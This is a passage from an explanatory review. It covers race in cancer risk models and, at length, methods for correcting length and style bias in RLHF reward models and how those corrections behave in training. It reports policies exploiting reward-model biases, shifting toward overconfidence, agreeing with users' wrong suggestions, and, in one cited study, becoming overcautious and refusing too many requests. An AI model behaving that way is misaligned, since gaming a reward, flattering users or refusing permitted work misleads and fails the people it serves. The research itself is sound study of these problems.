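Chen and colleagues then applied the most effective method only to unprivileged groups, leaving all other decisions unchanged. Those groups kept their gains, and accuracy was about the same in 28 of the 32 tasks. The gap in favorable decisions was significantly wider than with the full method in 16 tasks, so this version would rank lower on a standard fairness score even though it spared the privileged group. It also raised the overall share of favorable decisions by about one percentage point, which may not be possible when the number of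 loans or places is fixed.

### Leaving race out of a cancer model

People in medicine have long disagreed about whether risk models should include race. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race for 4,230 patients in Southern California who had had surgery. Within three years, the cancer returned in 9.5% of white patients, 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients, and 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients.

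The table shows what happens if doctors follow up closely on everyone with a predicted risk above 5%. In each pair, the first figure is for the model without race and the second for the model with it. Net benefit is a percentage of the best achievable score. At this threshold, one missed recurrence counts as much as 19 false alarms.

| Patients | Recurrences missed | False alarms among patients without recurrence | Net benefit |
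|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7% → 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5% → 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2% → 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7% → 67.5% |

Khor and colleagues found that leaving race out of a model for predicting recurrence led to more missed recurrences in every minority group and fewer among white patients. It also made risk estimates less accurate for Black patients, too high for those at low risk and too low for those at high risk. They conclude that simply omitting race can worsen care for minority patients.

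The evidence is more mixed than that conclusion suggests. For Black patients, the model with race missed slightly fewer recurrences but caused many more false alarms, so its net benefit was lower. Including race also widened the gap between the highest and lowest group false-alarm rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Some groups were small, so these estimates are very uncertain. For Hispanic patients, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of recurrences missed by the model without race runs from 6.0% to 18.6%.

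Other work finds useful information in race. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* reports that including race identified more of the Black and Hispanic women who would develop advanced cancer, but fewer of the Asian and white women who would. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* argues that race can help a model account for unequal data quality. Its colorectal cancer model lets family history count differently for Black participants.

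People can favor race-neutral equations while accepting that race is informative. Race is a social category, and its link with health largely reflects racism and unequal access to care. Including race can make those effects look biological, and it means judging a patient partly by a group average. Supporters of race-neutral equations also argue that patients with the same clinical findings should get the same care. Those who favor including race reply that equal treatment can produce unequal health when underlying risks differ.

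Better measurements can sometimes satisfy both sides. Khor and colleagues cite work on kidney function and urinary tract infections in which researchers replaced race with other variables without losing accuracy for any group. When no such variable is available, removing race discards information that would have helped some patients, while keeping it means relying on a stand-in for unmeasured causes.

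## Correcting reward models for length and style

In reward models, length is the same kind of stand-in. It reflects useful qualities that nobody has measured, such as thoroughness, but also padding. Developers noticed the problem because language models wrote much longer answers after training on human preferences, often without better content. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 finding by Singhal and others that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of the gains from existing reward models. Either those reward models had learned little besides length, or many of the longer answers were better.

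### What length carries

Hu and colleagues, who divide the quality of a response into desirability and information mass, tested the two parts separately. They assume that the quality of a response z to an instruction x has the form

Q(z | x) ∝ D(z | x) + H(z | x)

Desirability, D, is the probability that a judge accepts the response, regardless of length. Information mass, H, is the conditional entropy, which measures how much information the response adds to the instruction.

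Hu and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for which a judge compares a model's answer with a reference answer. GPT-4 wrote the answers and judged them. To vary desirability, they asked for answers that were, for example, biased, illogical or toxic, and kept the entropy close to that of ordinary answers. These answers won far fewer than half of the comparisons. To vary information mass, they used the concise and detailed answers described earlier, and the win rate rose with the entropy. The experiments support separate effects of desirability and information mass on the win rate, but it remains an assumption that these effects add up.

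People judged some of the same answers. The last column of the table shows the length-controlled win rate, a common adjustment that uses regression to estimate how often an answer would win if length had no effect.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Wins, human judges | Wins, GPT-4 as judge | Wins, GPT-4 with length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
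| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

People clearly preferred the answers in the last row to ordinary ones, but the two are about equal on the length-controlled score. The adjustment therefore removed something that people valued. Padding can also sway people, so their choices are an imperfect measure of quality. Hu and colleagues instead suggest comparing each answer with a reference of similar length, which brought GPT-4's win rates to within about one point of those from human judges.

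Hu and colleagues also had ten reward models score GPT-4's answers. All ten gave concise answers the lowest average score and detailed answers the highest, which they interpret as length bias. But human judges ranked the answers in the same order, so the order alone does not prove that the reward models overvalue length.

### A fixed penalty

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of length:

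corrected reward = r − λ · length

Huang and colleagues test this with λ = 0.001 per character, so 1,000 extra characters lower the reward by one point. In the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point loss lowers an even chance of being preferred to 27%. How much that matters depends on the reward model's scale. On a benchmark used by Fein and colleagues, better responses outscored worse ones by an average of 2.8 points with one reward model and 20.2 points with another. A one-point penalty is more than a third of the first margin and about a twentieth of the second.

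Even when the reward scale is known, the right length penalty is hard to find. Suppose that 100-word answers have an average reward of 1.0 and 300-word answers an average of 2.0, and that better content accounts for 0.6 of the difference and length bias for 0.4. If a 300-word answer scores 2.3 and a 100-word answer scores 1.5, the long answer leads by 0.8, but without the bias it would lead by 0.4. A penalty of 0.002 per word produces that smaller lead, while a penalty of 0.005 puts the short answer ahead by 0.2. The scores alone can't be used to choose the right penalty, because they show only the total difference of 1.0 and not how much of it comes from bias.

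A fixed penalty also subtracts as much for a necessary step in a proof as for a repeated sentence of the same length. Huang and colleagues tested 33 reward models and found that the penalty improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of responses. But it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length only from 0.29 to 0.21, and it left some models preferring shorter answers.

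### Two reward heads

ODIN, a method from 2024, learns the effect of length during training. It gives the reward model two final layers, or heads, which use the same internal representation. One head scores quality and the other scores length. After training, the developers discard the length head.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, build on this design. Besides the usual loss for ranking responses, they minimize three terms, which appear here without their weights:

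|corr(r_Q, L)| − corr(r_L, L) + |W_Q · W_L|

Here r_Q and r_L are the quality and length scores, L is the number of tokens in the response, and W_Q and W_L are the weights of the two heads. The first term pushes the correlation between the quality score and length toward zero. The second makes the length score track length, and the third keeps the two heads from using the same direction in the representation.

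If longer answers are better on average, the first term removes part of that difference. If true quality has a correlation of ρ with length, a score that is uncorrelated with length can have a correlation of at most √(1 − ρ²) with true quality, which is 0.87 when ρ = 0.5. Some length bias can also survive, because correlation measures only a straight-line trend. If a reward model favored medium-length answers over both short and long ones, its scores could have zero correlation with length.

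### Fitting the curve of reward against length

Huang and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that each reward is a true reward plus a bias that depends only on length:

r(x) = r*(x) + b(L)

They estimate r̄(L), the average reward at each length, by fitting a smooth curve that gives more weight to responses of similar length. The corrected difference between two responses is

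[ r(x₁) − r(x₂) ] − [ r̄(L₁) − r̄(L₂) ]

The calculation takes about 30 seconds on one processor for 300,000 scored responses. It relies on the assumption that, for any two lengths, the average true difference in quality is zero. If average true quality does vary with length, and q̄(L) is its value at length L, then r̄(L) = q̄(L) + b(L), and subtracting the curve leaves

r(x) − r̄(L) = r*(x) − q̄(L)

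The method removes the bias, but it also removes the entire average difference in quality between short and long answers. In the earlier example, it subtracts the full 1.0 and puts the short answer ahead by 0.2, as the excessive penalty did.

On RewardBench, combining this calibration with a fixed penalty raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across the 33 reward models. Calibration alone reduced the average correlation with length to 0.02. A similar correction for Markdown formatting (headers, lists and bold text) gained 1.86 points. These gains suggest that many of the models overvalued length and formatting on this benchmark.

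*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tests the same calibration on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses. In its easy pairs, the better response has the more elaborate style, and in its hard pairs, the worse response does. The table gives accuracy for the reward model FsfairX.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
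| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron editing | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Calibration left the model's overall accuracy unchanged but overcorrected the gap between easy and hard pairs. The model had scored 39 points higher on easy pairs than on hard ones, and after calibration it scored 20 points lower on the easy pairs. The same procedure nearly closed the gap for a second reward model, which then scored 69.5% on easy pairs and 67.0% on hard ones.

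The paper's own method, neuron editing, finds the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or the share of words the response has in common with the prompt. It then fixes their activity at the median value, which affects less than 2% of neurons. After this edit, FsfairX's accuracy rose slightly on easy pairs and fell slightly on hard ones. Word overlap with the prompt is also a questionable choice of spurious feature, since a relevant answer often has to repeat the question's terms.

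*CoLD* reports that calibrating for length lowered accuracy in mathematics, where reward models score each step of a solution. When calibrated scores were used to pick the best of 16 solutions, accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 44.8% to 39.0%. The paper notes that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning, so step length carries some real information.

FiMi-RM, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, introduced, learns the curve during training. They first train an ordinary reward model, length bias included. A small second network then receives only the length of a response and learns to produce a number r̂ that correlates as strongly as possible with the reward. Finally, the two networks take turns training, eight steps at a time, and the reward model minimizes

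ranking loss + |corr(r, r̂)|

The fitted curve was nearly straight up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A single penalty per token would therefore be too small for short responses or too large for long ones. Because r̂ can follow any curve, FiMi-RM can also remove a preference for medium-length answers, which ODIN might miss. It would do so even if the preference reflected real quality. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences may depend on length, for example when a user asks for detail.

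### Making rewards independent of length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from a causal definition of what a reward model should ignore. If T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been with length z, the reward should satisfy

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all lengths z and z′

Training on this requirement directly would take matched versions of each response at different lengths, which are hard to obtain. They instead impose a weaker condition, that rewards be statistically independent of length. They sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty to the ranking loss:

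λ · Σ over pairs of bins m and m′ of MMD(P_m, P_m′)

P_m is the distribution of rewards in bin m. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ, so the penalty pushes every bin toward the same average reward and the same spread. If long answers include both the best and the worst responses, the penalty also shrinks the gap between their rewards.

Quality and length can also be related without either causing the other. A knowledgeable writer may give answers that are both more accurate and longer. True quality would then not be independent of length, as the independence condition requires, even if changing an answer's length did not affect its quality.

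In a second version, Wang and colleagues apply the penalty separately to preferred and rejected responses. As with matching within classes in adversarial training, this lets longer responses have a higher average reward if people prefer them more often.

Neither version was consistently safer in tests on reviews. Wang and colleagues altered the training data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as comedy in films. They then trained language models to classify sentiment, using the corrected and uncorrected rewards. For film reviews that mentioned comedy, accuracy was 75.8% without correction, 89.5% with the first version and 56.4% with the second, although the second reduced the bias most. For restaurant and other business reviews, the second version raised accuracy above 97% for all three concepts tested. They left explaining this difference to future work.

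Other researchers have used information-theoretic penalties, which limit how much information a reward model retains about a response. These penalties favor information that predicts people's choices. Length also predicts those choices, so the penalty alone does not push the model to discard it.

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) construct matched pairs to train the reward model. Some pairs have similar content but different lengths, and others have similar lengths but different content. The method requires pairs of the first kind to have the same useful content, though it doesn't require short and long answers to be equally good on average. If the shorter version omits a helpful example, the reward model learns to ignore the omission.

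Robust reward model training (RRM), from 2024, treats any feature that does not depend on the prompt as an artifact and adds training examples to balance the data. Nobody has to specify which features are spurious. An exclamation mark is the same under any prompt, so it counts as an artifact. Taken literally, the rule also covers clear sentences and correct arithmetic, which improve an answer to almost any prompt. A long answer to a request for detail might keep its advantage, because its length suits the prompt.

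### When the preferred answer is longer

Bu and colleagues argue that existing methods overcorrect for length because they treat it the same way for every question. A request to "explain like I'm five" may call for a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy may need only a short one. They compared several corrections on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers. One balances the training data so that the preferred answer is longer by a given amount about as often as it is shorter by that amount.

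| Training method | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Failure rate, preferred answer longer | Failure rate, preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.622 | 0.51 | 0.195 | 0.642 |
| Length-balanced data | 0.591 | −0.11 | 0.443 | 0.372 |
| ODIN | 0.579 | −0.07 | 0.451 | 0.391 |
| Prompt-dependent correction | 0.632 | −0.02 | 0.305 | 0.466 |

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in the fourth column "length-sensitive" and take the higher failure rates there as evidence of overcorrection. But they selected these pairs only by whether the preferred answer was longer, without checking whether the question called for a long answer. A judge that always picks the longer answer never fails on these pairs and always fails on the others. Weakening a bias toward longer answers therefore tends to raise the failure rate on these pairs and lower it on the others, even if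 the correction removes no real information about quality.

Averaging the two failure rates doesn't reward always picking the longer answer, since that strategy would score 0.5. The average is 0.418 without correction, 0.408 with balanced data, 0.421 with ODIN and 0.385 with the prompt-dependent correction. By this measure, balanced data and ODIN did little harm. Much of their lost accuracy came from no longer favoring longer answers, which people often chose. The comparisons don't show how often people chose the longer answer because it was better.

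FiMi-RM's results have the same pattern, but Zhao and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They tested reward models on human comparisons of chatbot replies. People preferred the longer reply in 58% of the pairs.

| Correction | Qwen2.5-7B, all pairs | Preferred longer | Preferred shorter | Gemma2-9B, all pairs | Preferred longer | Preferred shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
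| Fixed penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

They treat the lower accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred reply as a sign that the model has dropped a shortcut. This is plausible because average accuracy across the two length groups rose from 68.8% to 69.7% with Qwen and from 64.2% to 67.7% with Gemma. But dividing pairs by length cannot show whether the model dropped a shortcut or lost real signal, since it doesn't identify the pairs in which the extra length was useful.

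The loss of accuracy from a correction also depends on the data. In tests by Bu and colleagues, ODIN reduced accuracy by 4.3 points on WebGPT and 6.3 points on technical questions from Stack Exchange, but by only 0.3 points on chatbot replies from the same source that Zhao and colleagues used. Length may be a better indicator of quality in answers to factual and technical questions than in conversation, although annotators' habits could also differ between the datasets.

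### Letting the prompt decide

The prompt-dependent correction keeps ODIN's length head instead of discarding it. A third head reads only the prompt and decides how much length should count:

r(x, y) = r_Q(x, y) + w(x) · r_L(x, y)

Length hardly matters for a prompt when w(x) is close to zero, and a longer answer gains more when w(x) is large. The three heads train together on the preference data, and the extra head adds less than 1% to scoring time.

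To check whether the weights made sense, Bu and colleagues took pairs of answers to questions about academia, cooking, baking and law. They lengthened one answer in each pair and shortened the other, then did the reverse. The difference in accuracy between the two versions shows how strongly a reward model relies on length. The uncorrected model relied heavily on length in every category, and ODIN relied on it much less. The prompt-dependent model's reliance varied with how strongly human ratings correlated with length in each category.

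That agreement does not prove that the model uses length only where it helps. The method preserves more of what people preferred, including their biases, because the weights come from the same human choices as the rest of the model. If annotators rewarded padding in legal answers, the model would learn to reward it too.

The method beat both balanced data and ODIN in all five of Bu and colleagues' comparisons, but it beat the uncorrected model in only two, WebGPT (63.2% against 62.2%) and chatbot replies (65.1% against 63.4%). It did worse than the uncorrected model on Stack Exchange (59.1% against 60.7%) and when they built the reward model on Llama-3-8B (63.3% against 64.5%) or Vicuna-13B (62.9% against 63.3%).

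### Reward models that penalize long answers

Fein and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by comparing answers whose correctness they know. For questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, they had a language model produce many solutions and selected one correct and one wrong solution per question. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. They then had the model expand the correct solutions to an average of 477 words while keeping the same answers. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

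The table shows how often five reward models did so. The last two columns give the results after Fein and colleagues removed a length direction from each model.

| Reward model | Concise correct | Verbose correct | Concise, after removal | Verbose, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
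| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favors longer answers. It did not reliably score short correct solutions above wrong ones, but it usually scored the correct solution higher when that was much longer. The four newer models, which include some of the highest-scoring ones available, penalize length instead. Their developers trained them on data curated to remove the preference for verbose answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this kind of correction can go too far. Some of the penalty could be deserved if the longer rewrites introduced mistakes or confusing explanations. But a reward model should not score a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one is wordy.

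To find the length direction, they average the model's internal representations of verbose correct solutions and subtract the average for concise ones. They then delete that direction from every representation, as in other projection methods. Because each pair shares the same question and answer, the direction should reflect verbosity more than correctness. The method can correct a bias toward either long or short answers, since it doesn't assume that longer answers score too high. It narrowed the gap in all five models and hardly changed their accuracy on concise solutions, except for DeBERTa's.

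Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a broad benchmark covering areas such as safety, reasoning and chat, fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The largest drop among the newer models was from 79.8% to 77.9%, while Skywork-Llama-8B rose from 89.4% to 89.5%. Fein and colleagues report that the intervention passed a statistical test for no significant loss, but they set the test to tolerate a drop of up to five points.

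The RewardBench2 results also show why correlation with length is a poor measure of bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalized verbosity most heavily in the mathematics test, yet its rewards on RewardBench2 had a positive correlation of 0.37 with length. Removing the length direction raised the correlation to 0.44. Reducing it to zero would have pushed the model toward shorter answers and could have worsened its bias against verbosity. In DeBERTa, which did favor verbosity, the same change lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07.

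### Biases that resisted removal

The same approach worked fairly well for expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing the uncertainty direction almost eliminated this drop.

Correcting for stated confidence had mixed results. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on questions it could answer. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. In Skywork-Llama-8B, it erased useful information and lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing only half of each component left that model's correlation at 0.35.

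Agreement with the user was harder to correct. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues built a direction from answers that agreed or disagreed with the user. On BigBench, a set of varied reasoning tasks, removing this direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, its acceptance of the correction also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. With AllenAI-Llama-8B on the mathematics questions, removing the direction raised agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7% and reduced acceptance of corrections from 96.3% to 27.6%.

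A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, but the models appear to represent helpful and harmful agreement with users in much the same way. Linear classifiers struggled to separate the two, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77 where guessing gives 0.5. Deleting agreement as a whole therefore removes the helpful kind along with the harmful kind.

Fein and colleagues also count a preference for particular models' writing styles as resistant. They measured how much more probable a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations were usually weak, averaging about 0.1 in strength, but one reached 0.37. The evidence that a linear correction would fail is less convincing for style than for agreement. Classifiers initially detected style with scores of 0.66 to 0.85, but deleting a single direction lowered these to between 0.53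 and 0.62.

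## What happens when a policy is trained on a corrected reward

The reward corrections described so far were mostly tested on fixed sets of responses. During training, a policy keeps producing new responses and shifts toward whatever the corrected reward scores highly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls the fixed set the audit distribution and argues that a correction can appear to work on it and still fail during training.

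### Why a correction can stop working

Suppose reward rises by 1 point per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in the audit set. The developers subtract that amount, so reward no longer rises with length there. But if the trained policy rarely pads its answers, the original reward may rise by only 0.2 points per 100 tokens among its responses. The corrected reward then falls by 0.8 points per 100 tokens, so further training favors shorter answers even when the extra words are useful.

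The correction also leaves the reward model's other biases in place. Training usually maximizes reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model π₀. The best policy under this objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give a careful 300-token answer, which scores 5.0, and a confident 100-token answer, which scores 4.5. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the careful answer 62% of the time. Subtracting 1 point per 100 tokens changes the scores to 2.0 and 3.5, and the policy then gives the careful answer only 18% of the time. It now sounds confident more often, although nobody changed how the reward model scores confidence. Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift from one bias to another reward bias substitution.

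Some such changes don't affect ranking accuracy. For example, doubling both original scores would keep their order but raise the careful answer's share from 62% to 73%.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, minus a length penalty:

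reward = r − λ · tokens / 100

They trained four models with different random seeds at each of three penalty levels, for 600 steps each.

| Measure | Original model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, multiple choice | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form answers | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
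| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. Training without the penalty hardly changed confidence or accuracy, which suggests the penalty caused the later decline. At λ = 8, the changes in confidence and accuracy were both statistically significant, though the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was wide, from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, responses were significantly shorter, but most of the other changes could have been due to chance.

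The model became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. Its average confidence exceeded its TriviaQA accuracy by 24 points at λ = 0 and by 43 points at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase, and higher confidence accounts for the other 4.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift to hedging. Language models can write more when they are uncertain, adding qualifications and alternatives, and a length penalty discourages this. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower. The penalty and the reward model would both push the policy toward confident answers.

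The experiment did not test this mechanism directly, for example by checking whether the reward rises with stated confidence among equally long responses to the same prompt. Less hedging could explain the higher confidence, but it's less clear why it would make the model get more trivia questions wrong. The researchers also did not measure whether the penalized models refused more questions, which would lower accuracy without any loss of knowledge, though they consider this unlikely. If the penalty damaged the answers directly, "overcorrection" would be a better description than "substitution".

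The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and one language model graded the TriviaQA answers. It did not measure response quality on prompts like those used in training, so the shorter responses may have been better or worse for ordinary requests.

Other evidence suggests that such a policy has many biases to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit of the same reward model, which found that it rewarded 10 of 17 tested attributes that a language model judge rated unfavorably, including triple spaces between words and made-up supporting details. They also cite a 2025 study in which policies trained with a fixed length penalty still got worse late in training, becoming overcautious and refusing too many requests. The study showed this only through examples and did not compare these policies with unpenalized ones.

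A length penalty might also encourage a policy to agree with users. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. But the training experiment did not clearly show that the penalty increased agreement. When users challenged correct answers, the policies abandoned 58% of them at λ = 0, 65% at λ = 4 and 60% at λ = 8.

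### Choosing the best of 64 responses

A reward model can also be used to select responses without training the policy further. In best-of-N selection, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt affect the selection, whereas a correlation computed over a whole dataset also reflects differences between prompts.

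Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with corrected rewards of 1.0 and 0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with corrected rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. The correlation between reward and length across all four answers is zero, yet the shorter answer has the higher reward for both prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested two published corrections on 64 responses per prompt. The corrections were Huang and colleagues' calibration for length and Fein and colleagues' deletion of a length direction. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, calibration reduced the average strength of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average strength within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116.

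The table shows length-controlled win rates for the responses selected after each correction against those the uncorrected reward model selected. A win rate of 50% means no difference.

| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, uncorrected | After calibration | After deletion | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
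| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After calibration, all three Skywork models went from favoring longer answers to favoring shorter ones. On GSM8K, calibration had the opposite effect, leaving all five reward models with a positive correlation between length and reward within prompts. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy there fell from 71.5% to 67.9%, while the other four models' accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

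A pooled correlation near zero is therefore poor evidence that length no longer affects selection. But the correlation within prompts did not predict quality well. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest correlation after calibration and still improved slightly, while AllenAI-Llama-8B had almost none after deletion and did worst. Calibration's effects on the win rate were small, and the length-controlled score is somewhat sensitive to length. The researchers used one untuned calibration setting for every model, so a weaker correction might have done better. They did not measure confidence or other biases in the selected responses, so we can't tell from these results whether one bias replaced another.

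### How a small length penalty can get its full effect

Developers also penalize length when they train models to reason, mostly to save computation. The reward there usually comes from checking the final answer, so a loss of accuracy is easier to see than with a learned reward model. GRPO is a common training method for this too. It turns the rewards of a group of sampled answers into advantages, which determine how strongly training reinforces or discourages each answer:

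Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the reward is rᵢ = cᵢ + λsᵢ, where cᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and sᵢ is minus the length in thousands of tokens. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, point out what happens when every answer in the group is correct. The average reward is 1 + λ · average(s) and the standard deviation is λ · SD(s), so

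Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − average(s)) / (λ · SD(s)) = (sᵢ − average(s)) / SD(s)

The weight λ cancels, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The table shows this for four correct answers.

| Length in tokens | Reward, λ = 0.1 | Reward, λ = 0.001 | Advantage in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.34 |
| 2,000 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | 0.997 | −0.45 |
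| 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.996 | −1.34 |

Making the penalty 100 times smaller changes nothing, and training still discourages the two longer answers even though they are correct. If the 4,000-token answer were wrong, the advantages at λ = 0.001 would be 0.580, 0.577 and 0.575 for the correct answers and −1.73 for the wrong one. Length would then have little effect, as the developers intended.

The problem grows as the model improves. If each answer is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, all 16 answers in a group are correct 19% of the time. At a probability of 0.99, this rises to 85%.

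The weight also cancels when every answer is wrong, if the penalty applies to wrong answers. Training then reinforces the shortest wrong answer, even though a hard problem may need more reasoning. In the experiment on overconfidence, the cancellation was not exact because the reward model's scores differed among the answers in a group.

### Penalties on wrong answers

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied how length penalties can make a reasoning model collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems using GRPO with groups of 16 answers. In every run in the table, correct answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. The runs in the last column also applied a length term to wrong answers, with a weight of only 0.01. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the average number of tokens.

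| Training step | Bonus only, first run | Bonus only, second run | Length term on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 | 88.8%, 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 |

At step 400, the model with the extra term had lost one point of accuracy and nearly halved its token use, but by step 800 it had collapsed. A developer who stopped checking at step 400 would have called the training a success. Runs with weights of 0.05 and 0.10 also collapsed.

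Lee and colleagues conclude that continuous length penalties on wrong answers are a primary cause of collapse. All eight methods they tested with such penalties collapsed, compared with one of six methods that adjusted only correct answers or used a simple threshold. But one of the two bonus-only runs in the table also collapsed, at about the same time and to about the same accuracy as the run with the extra 0.01 term, so the table alone isn't enough to establish that the term caused the collapse.

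The printed formula also contradicts the paper's explanation, which assumes that longer wrong answers lose more reward. The formula subtracts 0.01 · (1 − ℓ/L), where ℓ is the answer's length and L the maximum, so a very short wrong answer would lose almost 0.01 and one of maximum length would lose nothing. If the researchers trained with this formula, the term discouraged short wrong answers, and something else, such as the shared bonus for short correct answers, must have caused the collapse. Another of their runs avoids this ambiguity because it subtracted 0.3 · ℓ/L from every answer, right or wrong. That run ended at 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

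They also argue that advantages can grow without limit when all the answers in a group are wrong and their lengths become nearly equal. But dividing by the standard deviation bounds the advantages. With two answers of different lengths they are always 1 and −1, and with 16 answers none can exceed about 3.9. Because the weight cancels, a simpler explanation seems to be that the push toward shorter answers stays just as strong when the differences in length become tiny.

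### Penalizing only correct answers

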